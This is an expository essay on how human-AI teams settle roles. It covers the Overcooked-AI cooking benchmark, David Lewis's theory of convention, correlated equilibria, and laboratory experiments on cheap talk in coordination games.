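# Agreeing on Roles Before Acting: Conventions in Human-AI Teams and Language Models That Write Them

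## The coordination problem and the Overcooked-AI kitchen

Two cooks are making soup in a shared kitchen. The pot needs onions, and somebody has to fetch a plate before the soup can be served. If both cooks go for the onions, nobody fetches a plate, and the finished soup sits in the pot. Fetching onions is a reasonable choice for either cook, since the soup needs them. Game theorists call this a coordination problem, in which there are several good ways to act together and each person does well only if their choice fits the other's. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road and must each swerve left or right have the same problem.

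Researchers who want an AI system to work alongside people also face this coordination problem. Many study it in Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the commercial video game *Overcooked*. Two players make and serve soup for a shared score, and one can be a person and the other software.

### Why skill does not settle who does what

Suppose the two cooks choose at the same time and cannot see or hear each other. Each gets 20 points if the soup is served and nothing otherwise. These numbers are only illustrative. Each cell lists cook A's points first, then cook B's.

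| | B fetches onions | B fetches the plate |
|---|---|---|
| A fetches onions | 0, 0 | 20, 20 |
| A fetches the plate | 20, 20 | 0, 0 |

Two of the four cells give the pair a payoff of 20. In either one, a cook who switches jobs alone reduces the payoff to zero, so neither cook has a reason to switch. Game theorists call such a pair of choices an equilibrium, and this game has two equally good ones.

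Suppose A thinks B will go for the onions with probability p. A then expects an average of 20p points from fetching the plate and 20(1 − p) from fetching onions. The plate is the better choice if p is above one half, the onions are better if p is below it, and the two are equally good at exactly one half. Each player's choice therefore depends entirely on a guess about what the other will do. If both toss a coin, they serve the soup half the time and average 10 points.

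Making the cooks better at cooking doesn't solve the coordination problem. If both work twice as fast, a well-matched pair might serve two soups and earn 40 points, but it earns 40 in both of the good cells, so the tipping point stays at one half. Two skilled cooks who both go to the onion box still have no plate, and if anything, their mismatch loses more points than it would for slower cooks.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) give an even simpler example in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two strangers each pull one of ten identical levers and earn a point if they pull the same one. They can only pick at random, so they match one time in ten. Now suppose one lever is worth 0.9 points instead of 1. If both strangers choose among the other nine levers, they match one time in nine and earn about 0.11 points on average. If both choose the 0.9 lever, they earn 0.9 points every time.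 The lever with the lowest reward is the best choice because it is the only one that two strangers can single out without talking.

One arrangement usually stands out in a kitchen because one cook is nearer the onions. Suppose A on onions and B on the plate still earns 20, while the reverse earns only 12 because the walks are longer. Both cooks then have a reason to choose the first arrangement. Even so, if A thinks B is going for the onions with probability p, A should take the plate whenever 12p exceeds 20(1 − p), that is, whenever p is above 62.5%.

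*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), which introduced Overcooked-AI, illustrates such a case. A person stands close to the plates and a cooked soup. The kitchen's layout makes it best for the person to turn round and load onions while the AI agent serves, but the person is probably about to pick up a plate. An agent that expects the person to take the best role keeps walking towards its own plates, and the pair ends up with two plates and one soup.

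### The rules of the game

An Overcooked-AI kitchen is a small grid of square tiles. The cooks can walk only on floor tiles. To use a counter, pot, ingredient box, plate stack or the serving area, a cook must stand next to its tile and face it. The cooks cannot walk through each other, so one can block the other in a narrow passage.

At every time step, each cook takes one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay still, or "interact". The effect of "interact" depends on the tile in front of the cook. At an onion box, the cook picks up an onion, and at an empty counter, the cook puts down whatever it is carrying.

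In Carroll and colleagues' original version, a soup needs three onions. A cook can hold only one item at a time, so each onion reaches the pot in a separate trip or handover. Once all three are in, the soup cooks for 20 time steps. A cook then brings a plate to the pot, lifts the soup onto it and delivers it to the serving area, which earns the team 20 points. The boxes and stacks never run out. If no item passes over a counter, one soup takes nine uses of "interact": six for the onions, one to pick up the plate, one to take the soup and one to serve it. The cooks spend the rest of their time walking, waiting and getting out of the way.

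Carroll and colleagues score a round over 400 time steps. A later user study in *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (Aroca-Ouellette et al., 2025) ran the game at five steps a second, a speed at which a 400-step round lasts 80 seconds. An onion soup occupies its pot for at least 20 steps, so a single pot can yield at most 20 soups per round, or 400 points, even if the cooks fill and empty it instantly.

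The team shares the points, no matter who carried the plate. Both players can see the whole kitchen, including where the other cook is standing, what that cook is holding and how full each pot is, but neither can see what the other intends to do next. Because the soup takes 20 steps to cook, the order of tasks matters as well as who does them. A cook who fetches a plate as soon as the pot is full will have to wait with it, and could have spent those steps filling a second pot. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues point out that if only one soup is cooking and both cooks fetch a plate, one of the trips is redundant.

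Scores from different papers do not always come from the same game. The 2019 version has only onions. The developers' description of the software, HumanCompatibleAI's *Overcooked-AI*, allows "up to 3 ingredients" in a soup, and the newer version adds tomatoes and lets researchers define their own orders. Because recipes can differ in size, the program can't wait for a full pot to start cooking, so a cook has to use "interact" once more. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, thought that this extra action changed the game considerably for human players. They modified the newer version so that every order had three items and the pot started by itself. *Collaborative cooking*, a separate implementation, has tomatoes instead of onions, according to its documentation, and eight actions instead of six because a cook turns and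 steps separately.

### Five kitchens

A kitchen's floor plan, called its layout, largely determines what the two players have to agree on. *Efficient Human-AI Coordination via Preparatory Language-based Convention* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses five layouts. Carroll and colleagues designed Counter Circuit and Asymmetric Advantages, Yu and colleagues added Distant Tomato and Many Orders, and the fifth is called Soup Coordination.

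| Layout | Where the cooks stand | Pots | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | One kitchen, around a long central counter | Two | Onions |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Two separate kitchens | Two | Onions |
| Soup Coordination | Two separate kitchens | One, between them | Onions and tomatoes |
| Distant Tomato | Two separate kitchens | Two, between them | Onions and tomatoes |
| Many Orders | One kitchen | Three | Onions and tomatoes |

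In Counter Circuit (Guan and colleagues write "Counter Circle"), the onions are at the bottom, the plates on the left and the pots at the top, with a long counter in the middle. Each cook can carry onions all the way around the counter, but two cooks doing this must avoid blocking each other. A quicker but less obvious method is for one cook to place onions on the counter and the other to pick them up on the far side and put them in the pot. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues use a similar choice to explain why it is difficult to work with a new partner. Carrying onions alone earns a moderate score with any partner, while passing them earns more if the partner collects them and wastes effort if not.

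The Asymmetric Advantages layout has the same structure as the 20-and-12 example. The cook on the left is close to the serving area and far from the onions, and the opposite is true for the cook on the right. Each can make and serve a soup alone, so a pair can score without dividing the work, but it scores more if the right-hand cook loads the pots and the left-hand cook serves.

In Soup Coordination, the two cooks have nearly mirror-image kitchens, each with its own onions, tomatoes, plates and serving area, and share only the pot. Neither cook's position suits them to a particular job, so they have to agree on which soup to make, who fills the pot and who empties it.

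In Distant Tomato, the difficulty is choosing which soup to make. Onions, plates and pots are close together, but the tomatoes are a long walk away. Under the rules of Yu and colleagues, an onion soup cooks for 20 steps and a tomato soup for 10. Both earn 20 points, and a soup that mixes the two ingredients earns nothing. The extra walking outweighs the shorter cooking time, so a pair that cares only about points should make onion soup. But a person may prefer to make tomato soup, and a partner who keeps adding onions then ruins every pot the person has started.

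The Many Orders layout has onions on the left, tomatoes on the right, plates on both sides and a row of three pots along the top. It accepts three recipes: all onion, all tomato, and one onion with two tomatoes. Each cook has a pot close by, but a pair can easily leave the middle pot unused. To keep all three pots in use, the cooks must decide who looks after the middle one.

Guan and colleagues label the tiles of this kitchen with coordinates, counting rows from the top and then columns from the left. There are onions at (2,1), tomatoes at (2,5), pots at (1,2), (1,3) and (1,4), plates at (4,1) and (4,5), and a serving point at (5,3). An instruction such as "fetch an onion at (2,1)" refers to one box on the left wall.

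### Training a partner and testing it

A policy is a rule that gives a player's action in every situation. It can be a neural network, a page of hand-written code or, loosely, a person's habits. It can include reactions, such as "if the other cook is holding an onion, fetch a plate". J(π₁, π₂) is the average number of points that policies π₁ and π₂ earn together. In training, researchers usually count later points for slightly less. A best response to a partner is a policy that maximizes J while the partner's policy stays the same. In the table above, the best response to a cook who always fetches onions is to fetch the plate.

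Self-play trains an agent with copies of itself. The training program adjusts both policies together to maximize J, and researchers can also test the trained policies in self-play by having them play each other. When a game has several equally good solutions, training can end at any of them. On the two-cook table, one training run might end with A on onions and B on the plate, and a separate run might end with the jobs reversed. Each pair scores 20 when its own members play together. But if A from the first run plays with B from the second, both reach for the onions, nobody fetches a plate, and they score nothing.

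That second test, cross-play, pairs agents that were trained independently. Each training run settles on a learned convention, an arbitrary choice among equally good ways of playing. (The philosopher David Lewis used "convention" more strictly, for a regularity that people follow because they expect each other to follow it.) In the full game, an agent could see its partner walking towards the onions and change its own plan. It has little chance to learn this in self-play, because its partner always does its usual job during training. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) measure the resulting loss as the difference between the self-play and cross-play scores, though they argue that in Overcooked most of it comes from agents meeting unfamiliar positions and little from clashing conventions.

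Zero-shot coordination means playing well with a new partner at the first meeting, without having agreed on how to play the game. In Hu and colleagues' strict version, designers may agree on a training method but not on the strategies it produces. They train their agents separately, and the agents then meet once, with no time to change their policies. Other researchers use the term for any first meeting with an unknown partner, including a person. This looser sense is more useful here because a human player has not been through any such training.

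Training with people is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a human model, which is a policy fitted to recordings of human play. The simplest way to get one is behaviour cloning. For each moment in the recordings, the program adjusts the policy to give a higher probability to the action the person took in that state of the kitchen. This is ordinary classification, with the six possible actions as the classes. The policy copies what people did without representing why they did it, so it is least reliable in states that the recordings do not cover.

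An agent can train with a human model, learning something close to a best response to it, or be tested with one in place of people. Carroll and colleagues fit a separate model to each half of their recordings, using one for training and the other for testing, so that an agent is not tested with the same partner it trained with.

A scripted partner needs no recordings because a researcher programs it to follow a fixed preference. Yu and colleagues' scripts include "Onion Placement", which always tries to put onions into a pot, "Delivery", which serves a finished soup whenever there is one, and a mixed script that spends half its time on each job. When a script has no task that fits its preference, it walks to a random empty tile.

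A scripted partner never adapts, so it tests only half of the coordination problem. Its choice does not depend on any guess about the other cook. The agent only has to find out which script it is facing, by watching or by being told, and then do the other job.

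## What a convention is, and how it differs from a plan

When both cooks are people, each has to guess what the other will do. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis asked how people who repeatedly face the same coordination problem come to guess right, often without discussing it. AI researchers still cite his answer, though many use "convention" to mean something else.

One of Lewis's examples is a telephone call that drops mid-conversation. Both people want to keep talking. If both call back, they get a busy signal, and if both wait, nothing happens, so exactly one of them has to call. In Oberlin, Ohio, where Lewis grew up, the original caller called back and the other person waited.

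This is the same problem as the onions and the plate, because the two people succeed by doing different things. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) uses the term "complementary coordination game" and gives the division of labour as an example. Lewis thought the contrast between doing the same thing and doing different things was only a matter of description. Calling and waiting are different actions, but "ring back if and only if you placed the call" is a single rule that both people follow. Similarly, two cooks with different jobs may both be following the rule "take the job nearest to you".

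### Lewis's definition, clause by clause

Lewis defines a convention as a certain kind of regularity, R, in how members of a population behave in a recurring situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) lists five conditions that R must meet. In the telephone example, R is "the original caller rings back and the other person waits", and the population is the people of the town.

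1. Everyone conforms to R. When a line drops, callers ring back and the people they called wait. Lewis later allowed for occasional exceptions.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform to R. The caller expects the other person to keep the line free, and the other person expects the phone to ring.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes. Both people want the call restored. If calls cost money, each would rather the other paid, but each would still rather pay than not talk.
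4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform to R, provided that at least all but one do. If the caller is ringing back, the other person would rather wait, and the caller wants them to wait too.
5. Some other regularity, R′, could have done the job. It must be impossible to follow both at once, and everyone must prefer that everyone follow R′, provided that at least all but one do. "The person who received the call rings back" is such a rule.

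The five conditions must also be common knowledge in the town, which means that everyone knows they hold, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) distinguishes this from merely knowing the same thing. Suppose every student in a class knows that the teacher will be late, but each thinks that nobody else knows. When one student says it aloud, the students learn nothing new about the teacher, but each now knows that the others know.

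Clause 4 is stricter than the condition for an ordinary equilibrium, in which nobody would gain by changing their own action. Lewis also requires that nobody would gain if one of the *other* people changed theirs. This extra requirement makes no difference in Overcooked-AI, because the cooks share one score and a change that loses points is worse for both, whichever cook makes it.

*Convention: Reply to Jamieson* (Lewis, 1976) explains that clauses 4 and 5 concern what people prefer now, although the clauses are easy to misread as predictions about what people would want if things were different. Before sailing past the Sirens, Odysseus preferred hearing their song while tied to the mast to hearing it untied, even though he knew the song would make him want to be free. Likewise, the townspeople don't need to know how they would feel after years under the opposite telephone rule. They only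 need to prefer, now, a world where everybody follows that rule to one where everybody but one person does.

Lewis revised the definition in 1975. In the version that Silvio Pinto sets out, the belief that others conform must also give each person a good reason to conform. This rules out cases in which people expect each other's behaviour but would act the same way without that expectation.

### Agreement, precedent and salience

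Lewis's definition leaves open how people come to expect the same thing. He discusses three ways.

Agreement is the obvious way to coordinate. When two people arrange today to meet tomorrow, each shows where they intend to go and sees the other take this in. Each can then expect the other to expect them there, and perhaps reason a step or two further. They only have to state their intentions, not promise anything, and both can keep the right to change their minds, because each wants to turn up if they expect the other to. Lewis thought that a very strong promise removes the coordination problem altogether, because if one person will keep their word whatever happens, the other no longer has to guess what they will do.

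People can also rely on precedent, meaning what worked before, but precedents can be ambiguous. Suppose Ann rang Ben yesterday, the line dropped and Ann rang back. Today Ben rings Ann and the line drops again. Yesterday's success fits both "Ann rings back" and "the original caller rings back", but today Ann would ring back under the first rule and Ben under the second. If each of them has been the original caller before, and the original caller has always rung back, only the second rule still fits. A cook who loaded onions from the right-hand kitchen and then moves to the left-hand one faces the same ambiguity, because the job might belong to that cook or to whoever is on the right.

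Without an agreement or a precedent, people may still coordinate on an option that stands out. Lewis calls this salience, and game theorists call the option a focal point. When the economist Thomas Schelling gave people unfamiliar coordination problems and did not let them communicate, they often did much better than chance by choosing whichever option was unique in some conspicuous way. A couple who lose each other in a department store may both head for the coffee bar because each knows that the other loves cappuccino. A focal point need not be a good option. The 0.9-point lever in Hu and colleagues' game is a focal point because it is the only one worth fewer points than the others. Lewis treats precedent as a special kind of salience, in which an option stands out because people chose it last time.

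An agreement, unlike a focal point, can settle on an option that has nothing special about it. If the two strangers in the lever game could talk first, and could tell the levers apart by position, they could agree on the fourth from the left and earn a full point instead of 0.9. People relying on a focal point don't send messages, so they both have to notice the same feature and give it the same importance. In a kitchen, a cook who looks at distances may think it obvious that the nearer cook should fetch the onions, while one who looks at what each of them is already carrying may find something else just as obvious.

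How sure people need to be depends on what they stand to lose. In one of Lewis's games, matching on option one gives each player 3 points and matching on option two gives each 1. A player who chooses option one while the other chooses option two loses 26 points, while a player who chooses option two while the other chooses option one gets 0. If a player thinks the other will choose option one with probability p, option one is worth 3p − 26(1 − p) on average and option two is worth 1 − p. Option one is better only when p is above 90%, so a player who is 80% sure should choose option two, even though both would do better by matching on option one. People may not be that confident that others will choose an option merely because it stands out. Lewis thought agreement an especially effective method because it produces strong expectations, including expectations about what the other person expects.

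### Is common knowledge necessary?

Philosophers have criticized nearly every part of Lewis's definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ken Binmore and Richard Moore both attacked the common-knowledge condition, which does look too strong. A caller who is confident that the other person will wait has enough reason to call back. She doesn't also need to know that he knows that she knows this, and nobody works through an endless series of such thoughts.

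The argument for requiring common knowledge is that it explains how each person can be confident about what the other will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on common knowledge gives the example of Liz and Robert, who are looking for each other in a shop with four floors. Robert should go to the second floor only if he thinks Liz is likely to go there. But Liz will go there only if she thinks he will, so he has to consider what she expects of him, and then what she thinks he expects of her. If it is common knowledge between them that both will go to the second floor, Robert already knows what Liz will do, what she expects of him, and what she thinks he expects of her.

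Lewis wrote that people rarely have expectations above about the fourth order (what I expect you to expect me to expect you to expect me to do), and that a situation that justifies such an expectation normally justifies the first-order one directly. He added in 1976 that the preferences and expectations in his definition can be unconscious in the everyday sense that people may never have thought about them. Scholars still disagree about what he meant by common knowledge. Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden argue that his notion is radically different from the later formal versions, while Peter Vanderschraaf and Giacomo Sillari think the differences are smaller.

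Tyler Burge raised a similar objection to clause 5. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe, as a matter of religion, that theirs is the only possible language. Burge thought that they still speak it by convention. Lewis answered a similar case, about marriage customs, by saying that people can have the required preferences without having considered the alternatives. This reply is less convincing when people believe that an alternative is impossible.

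The endless series of levels in common knowledge matters most when two people have no shared history and must choose at the same moment. Once a practice is under way, each person can rely on what the other has done before, and lacking the higher levels probably does little harm. Common knowledge therefore helps to explain how an agreement starts a convention, but it seems too much to require of every pair that already has one.

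### Traffic lights and correlated equilibria

A traffic light shows green to one driver and red to the other. Neither has a reason to ignore the light as long as the other obeys it. The driver facing red would risk a crash, and the driver facing green would wait unnecessarily. Robert Aumann called this kind of arrangement a correlated equilibrium. Each player receives a signal before acting, the signals are connected, and each player does best by following their own signal if the others follow theirs.

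Signals can also make a solution fairer. Suppose two friends want to have dinner together, but each prefers a different restaurant. If they meet, the friend at their preferred restaurant gets 2 points and the other gets 1; otherwise both get nothing. In one equilibrium, each friend independently goes to their own favourite with probability two thirds. They meet only four times in nine, and each averages two thirds of a point. If they instead use a coin toss they can both see to choose the restaurant, they always meet and each averages 1.5 points.

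Brian Skyrms and Peter Vanderschraaf argue that conventions in general are correlated equilibria. Their account covers some cases that Lewis's excludes, such as a rule Sugden describes for people who want the same object: fight for it if you already have it, and give way if you don't. When fighting is harmful enough, the rule is stable, and it looks like a convention about property. But a person who follows it would rather that other people always gave way, so it fails Lewis's clause 4.

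Lewis deliberately considered only situations in which people's interests mostly coincide. His definition already covers the traffic light, since drivers expect each other to stop on red and the opposite colours would have worked just as well. The Oberlin rule also has a signal, because each person knows which part to play from who placed the call. The two accounts disagree mainly about conflicts of interest, which two cooks with a shared score do not have.

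The difference that matters in the kitchen is that Lewis's definition of a convention requires a recurring situation, while a correlated equilibrium can exist on a single occasion. If two cooks each receive a list of tasks, and each does best by following their own list while the other follows theirs, they are in a correlated equilibrium the first time they play.

### What AI researchers call a convention

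*On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Shih, Sawhney and colleagues, 2021) starts from Lewis's idea of a convention as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem. It distinguishes rule-dependent behaviour, which follows from the task, from convention-dependent behaviour, which depends on the solution a particular partner has settled on. In the original Overcooked-AI, putting three onions in the pot is rule-dependent, while which cook carries them is often convention-dependent.

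Some tasks depend more on convention than others. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes Overcooked's Cramped Room kitchen as less dependent on convention than its Coordination Ring kitchen, and suggests that people might adapt quickly to AI players in such a simple setting.

Shih and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a game in which two players each pull one of four levers and score a point if both pull the same good one. In situation A, only lever 1 is good. In situation B, levers 2 and 4 are both good, so the players have to settle on one of them. The researchers had 23 pairs of people play a version of this game from separate rooms. The players could not talk but saw each other's choice after every try. Each pair had five tries at three situations and then moved on to three new ones. On the first try at the new situations, players did much better if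 the same two levers had been good in an earlier situation than if the two good levers were a new combination, as one would expect from Lewis's account of precedent.

The researchers then built the distinction into a neural network. A task module gives each action a probability based on the state of the game, and a separate module for each partner gives its own probabilities. The agent multiplies the two and rescales the results so that they add up to one. During training, a penalty pushes the task module towards the agent's average behaviour across all its partners:

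D(s) = Σₐ | gᵗ(a|s) − (1/n) Σᵢ πᵢ(a|s) |

Here gᵗ(a|s) is the probability that the task module gives to action a in state s, πᵢ is the agent's policy with partner i, and n is the number of partners. In situation A, every partner pulls lever 1, so the task module learns to give that lever nearly all the probability. In situation B, if half the partners use lever 2 and half use lever 4, it learns to give each lever a probability of one half. Suppose the module for a new partner then learns to favour lever 2 by 0.9 to 0.1. In situation B, the product also favours lever 2 by 0.9 to 0.1, while in situation A the agent still pulls lever 1.

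When the agent gets a new partner, it keeps the task module, starts a new partner module and trains both further. Shih and colleagues found that this generally worked better than the alternatives they tried in the lever game, a block-placing task and a small version of the card game Hanabi. The partners were software, though one test used policies derived from the human players' choices. The agent always knew which partner it had. The results support separating the task from the partner, but they do not show that the agent could adapt to a live person.

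In their formal model, a convention is a function that gives a partner's action based on the state of the game and the value of each option. This definition does not include expectations or common knowledge. *ConventionPlay* (2026) also omits them and defines a convention as a set of policies that work well together. A policy can belong to several sets, much as someone who speaks English and French can talk to speakers of either language. Some sets earn far more points than others.

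Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, measure conventions by their effects in Hanabi, a card game whose players cannot see their own cards and depend on hints from each other. They calculate how often a player who took every hint literally would play a wrong card, and subtract how often players actually do. This "convention gap" was 1.57 percentage points for agents trained to read hints literally and 21.68 points for the agents in the same series trained to read the most into them. People had a larger gap, 26.16 points, but averaged a lower score than the second group of agents, 18.52 to 24.16. Fukushima and Puphal point out that the gap is indirect evidence of conventions, because a partner who simply gives hints about playable cards also produces one.

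The people in that study came from a community that publishes its conventions and teaches them to new players. A written rule can still be a convention in Lewis's sense. These players use the rules in game after game, and a hint is useful only if the partner reads it the same way.

In a footnote, Guan and colleagues explain that they use "convention" to mean the action plan for the person and the AI, which a language model writes before play. They cite Shih and colleagues and a book on human rights law for the idea that people reach conventions before they work together, but the book calls for an "AI Convention" in the sense of a treaty. Lewis dealt with the treaty sense in his 1976 reply. States agreed in the Third Hague Convention of 1907 not to fight undeclared wars, but most of the wars they then fought were undeclared. Lewis concluded that there was no convention, because nobody kept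 to the agreement regularly.

A clearer name for what Guan and colleagues' language model produces is a written plan.

| | Lewis's convention | Learned convention | Written plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | A regularity that people follow because they expect others to | One of several good ways of playing, built into policies by training | A text that assigns roles, tasks and their order |
| When it exists | Once people follow it | Once the trained policies follow it | Once somebody has written it |
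| Must there be an alternative? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Must anyone expect anything? | Yes | No | No |

### Which plans are conventions?

Suppose two cooks read a plan, play one round and never meet again. They have solved their coordination problem by agreement, but using a plan once does not make it a convention. It is less clear what counts as one use. If the pair serves ten soups in that round, they face the question of who fetches the plate ten times. By the last soup, each cook may be relying on the previous nine as much as on the written plan.

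For Lewis, a plan can be a convention even if it is better than every alternative, as when one arrangement of jobs earns 20 points and the reverse earns 12. He did not mind if people called such conventions non-arbitrary. Clause 5 requires only that the alternative would also have held up, and here it would, because if both cooks expected the 12-point arrangement, neither would want to switch jobs alone and earn nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cailin O'Connor treats arbitrariness as a matter of degree that depends on how likely each solution was to emerge. On her view, the 20-point arrangement is a convention, but only slightly conventional if nearly every pair would end up with it.

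Lewis distinguishes a convention from a candidate for one, and a plan that one party never read is at most a candidate. If only A has seen it, A has no reason to think that B will follow it, and B could do so only by luck. Even if both have read it separately, neither may know that the other has, like the students who each think that nobody else knows about the teacher. Lewis also describes an office where everyone ignores a rule about where to number pages. People may call that rule a convention in the hope that it will become one.

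The case for calling a plan a convention is strongest when two people keep to it over several rounds, until each relies on the other to follow it. They no longer need to look at the text, and each would change jobs if the other reliably did so. Their behavior then meets Lewis's conditions for a convention. The plan started that convention, just as an appointment can start a habit of meeting at a certain café.

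Whether a person and an AI can have such a convention is less clear. Lewis considered someone who uses programmed machines to address envelopes in the customary way, and concluded that only the owner takes part in the convention, not the machines. The AI in Guan and colleagues' system carries out its list with skills trained beforehand, so on this view it is not a party to a convention. The person can still predict what the AI will do and adapt to it, which may be enough for a good score. On a looser reading, an AI could count as a party if it kept to its job because of what its partner had done in the past, and would switch if the partner's behaviour changed. An AI that carries out a fixed list does not meet that condition either.

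One of Guan and colleagues' examples shows a practice developing outside the plan. A volunteer told the AI to load onions while the volunteer delivered the soup, and then noticed that standing at the pot with a plate wasted time. The volunteer gave the same instruction again but put an onion in the pot before fetching the plate, found that this worked and kept doing it. This habit relied on the AI's predictable behaviour, but nothing in the example suggests that the AI came to rely on the extra onion, so it was not a convention between the two.

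Using the word "convention" for all these things makes research that agrees look contradictory. Hu and colleagues train agents not to depend on arbitrary conventions but to look for choices that need no guessing, while Guan and colleagues write "conventions" on purpose so that the person knows what was chosen. Both are responding to the fact that a stranger can't guess an arbitrary choice.

A higher score also becomes harder to explain, because a written plan might help by settling who does what or simply by describing a faster way of cooking. In Guan and colleagues' tests with people, the person also talked to the AI before each of the three rounds, so a pair that did better in the third round could have been following the latest instructions or relying on what had worked in the first two. An extra round with no conversation, and with an AI free to choose its own job, would help separate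 these explanations. A pair would carry on as before if it had a convention, but would have to go back to guessing if it had depended on the instructions.

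## How people settle roles and order before they act

If cook A says "I'll get the onions" before the game starts, cook B knows to fetch the plate. Nothing forces A to keep her word, and she loses nothing by saying it. Economists call such messages cheap talk and disagree about when people should believe them.

### Why a promise that binds nobody can work

In the two-cook kitchen, the pair earns 20 points if they take different jobs and nothing otherwise. Suppose A says she will fetch the onions. If B believes her, B does best by fetching the plate, and once A expects B to do that, she does best by fetching the onions. The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin call a message self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out whenever the listener believes it. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) uses the term to identify when talk should work.

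A's message is also self-signalling, which means that she wants B to believe it only if it is true. If she planned to fetch the plate, telling B "onions" would send both cooks to the plates and earn nothing, so B has no reason to doubt her.

B could still ignore everything A says. A would then have no reason to choose her words carefully, and both would have to guess again. Theory alone therefore can't predict whether people will use the chance to talk, so economists have tested this in experiments.

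### One speaker or two

Suppose the cooks enjoy one job more than the other. Whoever gets the onions gains 3 points, whoever fetches the plate gains 1, and both get nothing if they choose the same job. Each prefers the onions but would rather fetch the plate than have no soup. Game theorists call this the Battle of the Sexes, and the two friends who prefer different restaurants face the same problem.

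Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989), in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, had people play a game of this kind under four conditions: neither player could communicate, one could announce a planned action, both could announce one at the same time, or both could do so in three successive rounds. Ellingsen and Östling report in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* that pairs coordinated 48% of the time without messages, 95% with one speaker and 55% with one round of messages from both. Three rounds of two-way messages worked better than one round, but not as well as a single speaker.

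When only one person speaks, the message settles both jobs because the listener takes whatever is left, but when both speak, they can both claim the better job. In Farrell's model of this problem, people follow their messages if the messages fit together and otherwise fall back on randomizing. With the 3-and-1 payoffs above, cooks who can't talk each go for the onions three times in four and end up in different jobs 37.5% of the time. One simultaneous exchange raises that rate only to about 49%, because each cook claims the onions nine times in ten. Further rounds bring it closer to 50% but never above.

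Two cooks who share a score have no such conflict, but they can still clash by accident. If each names a job at random, their messages are compatible half the time. If they then choose jobs at random whenever the messages clash, they coordinate 75% of the time after one round of messages and about 94% after three. If only one cook speaks and the other believes the message, they coordinate every time after a single message.

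A single speaker also seems to help when people have private reasons for their preferences. In *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*, Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025) ran a Battle of the Sexes game in which each player had information the other lacked. About 80% of messages were truthful whether one player spoke or both did, but players earned more when only one spoke.

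In most of these experiments, people could announce only their own intentions. Saying "I'll get the onions and you get the plate" adds a request. Ellingsen and Östling point out that a request may not reveal the speaker's own plans, so it works only if the listener is willing to go along with it. A written plan for two cooks serves both purposes, because each cook can read what to do and what to expect from the other.

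### Aumann's objection

Talk is harder to trust when the best outcome is risky. Two hunters can each go after a stag, which takes both of them, or hunt hares alone. Robert Aumann used these payoffs, with the first hunter's points listed first:

| | B hunts hares | B hunts the stag |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts hares | 7, 7 | 8, 0 |
| A hunts the stag | 0, 8 | 9, 9 |

Hunting the stag together is best for both, but a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets nothing. If A thinks B will hunt the stag with probability q, she can expect 9q from hunting the stag and 7 + q from hunting hares, so the stag is the better choice only when q is above seven eighths.

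Suppose B says, "I'll hunt the stag." Aumann noticed that B wants A to believe this whatever B plans to do. If B hunts the stag, he needs A's help, and if he hunts hares, he gets 8 points instead of 7 when A hunts the stag. B would therefore make the same promise whether or not he meant it, so Aumann concluded that the promise carries no information.

Farrell and Rabin thought the argument was strong but suspected that talk would lead people to hunt the stag anyway. If B expects A to believe him, he does better by keeping his promise, since hunting the stag then earns him 9 and hunting hares only 8. Farrell thought a lot depended on whether B chooses his action before or after he speaks. If B has already chosen, Aumann's objection is compelling, because B can only be trying to influence A. If B speaks first, he may persuade himself as well as A to hunt the stag.

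### What people did in the laboratory

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, tested a version of the stag hunt. The safe action earned 800 points whatever the other player did, and the risky action earned 1,000 if both chose it and nothing otherwise, so a player who planned to play safe had no reason to mislead the other. In the last 11 of 22 rounds, both players chose the risky action 0% of the time without messages, 53% when one player could send a message and about 90% when both could. A second speaker made coordination harder in the Battle of the Sexes but helped here, probably because each player wanted reassurance that the other would take the risk.

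Kenneth Clark and colleagues then compared this game with one that had Aumann's payoff structure. When both players had announced the risky action, they chose it 96% of the time in the first game but only 50% in the second. This is the best evidence for Aumann, because the messages were the same and the payoffs made them less believable. Messages still had some effect in the second game, where people chose the risky action 42% of the time with them and 19% without.

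Charness got a very different result with a single speaker. He had 252 people in Barcelona play ten rounds, with new partners and a newly drawn sender each round. The sender filled in a slip of paper reading "I intend to play [A or B]", and both players then chose. Senders announced the risky action 95% of the time, and pairs reached the better outcome in 86% of games, against 16% in sessions without messages. Raising the risk hardly changed the success rate. In one version of the game, the risk was justified if the partner had a two-thirds chance of cooperating, and pairs succeeded 84% of the time. In another, the required chance was seven eighths, and pairs succeeded 86% of the time.

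Charness also tested Farrell's point about timing. In another set of sessions, senders had to record their action before filling in the slip, and the receivers knew this. Senders still announced the risky action 82% of the time, but pairs reached the better outcome in only 38% of games. Of the six groups of players, two settled on the risky action, two on the safe one and two on neither. When Charness counted each group as a single observation, he could not distinguish these results from the results without messages. With so few groups, that test could easily miss a real difference. Pairs playing the same version of the game without messages reached the better outcome only 13% of the time, so the slips may still have helped somewhat.

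To test whether the 86% simply reflected a dislike of breaking written promises, Charness ran the same procedure with a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does. Senders promised to cooperate in 71 of 90 games but kept only 7 of those promises, so putting a promise in writing was not enough to make senders keep it when they earned more by breaking it.

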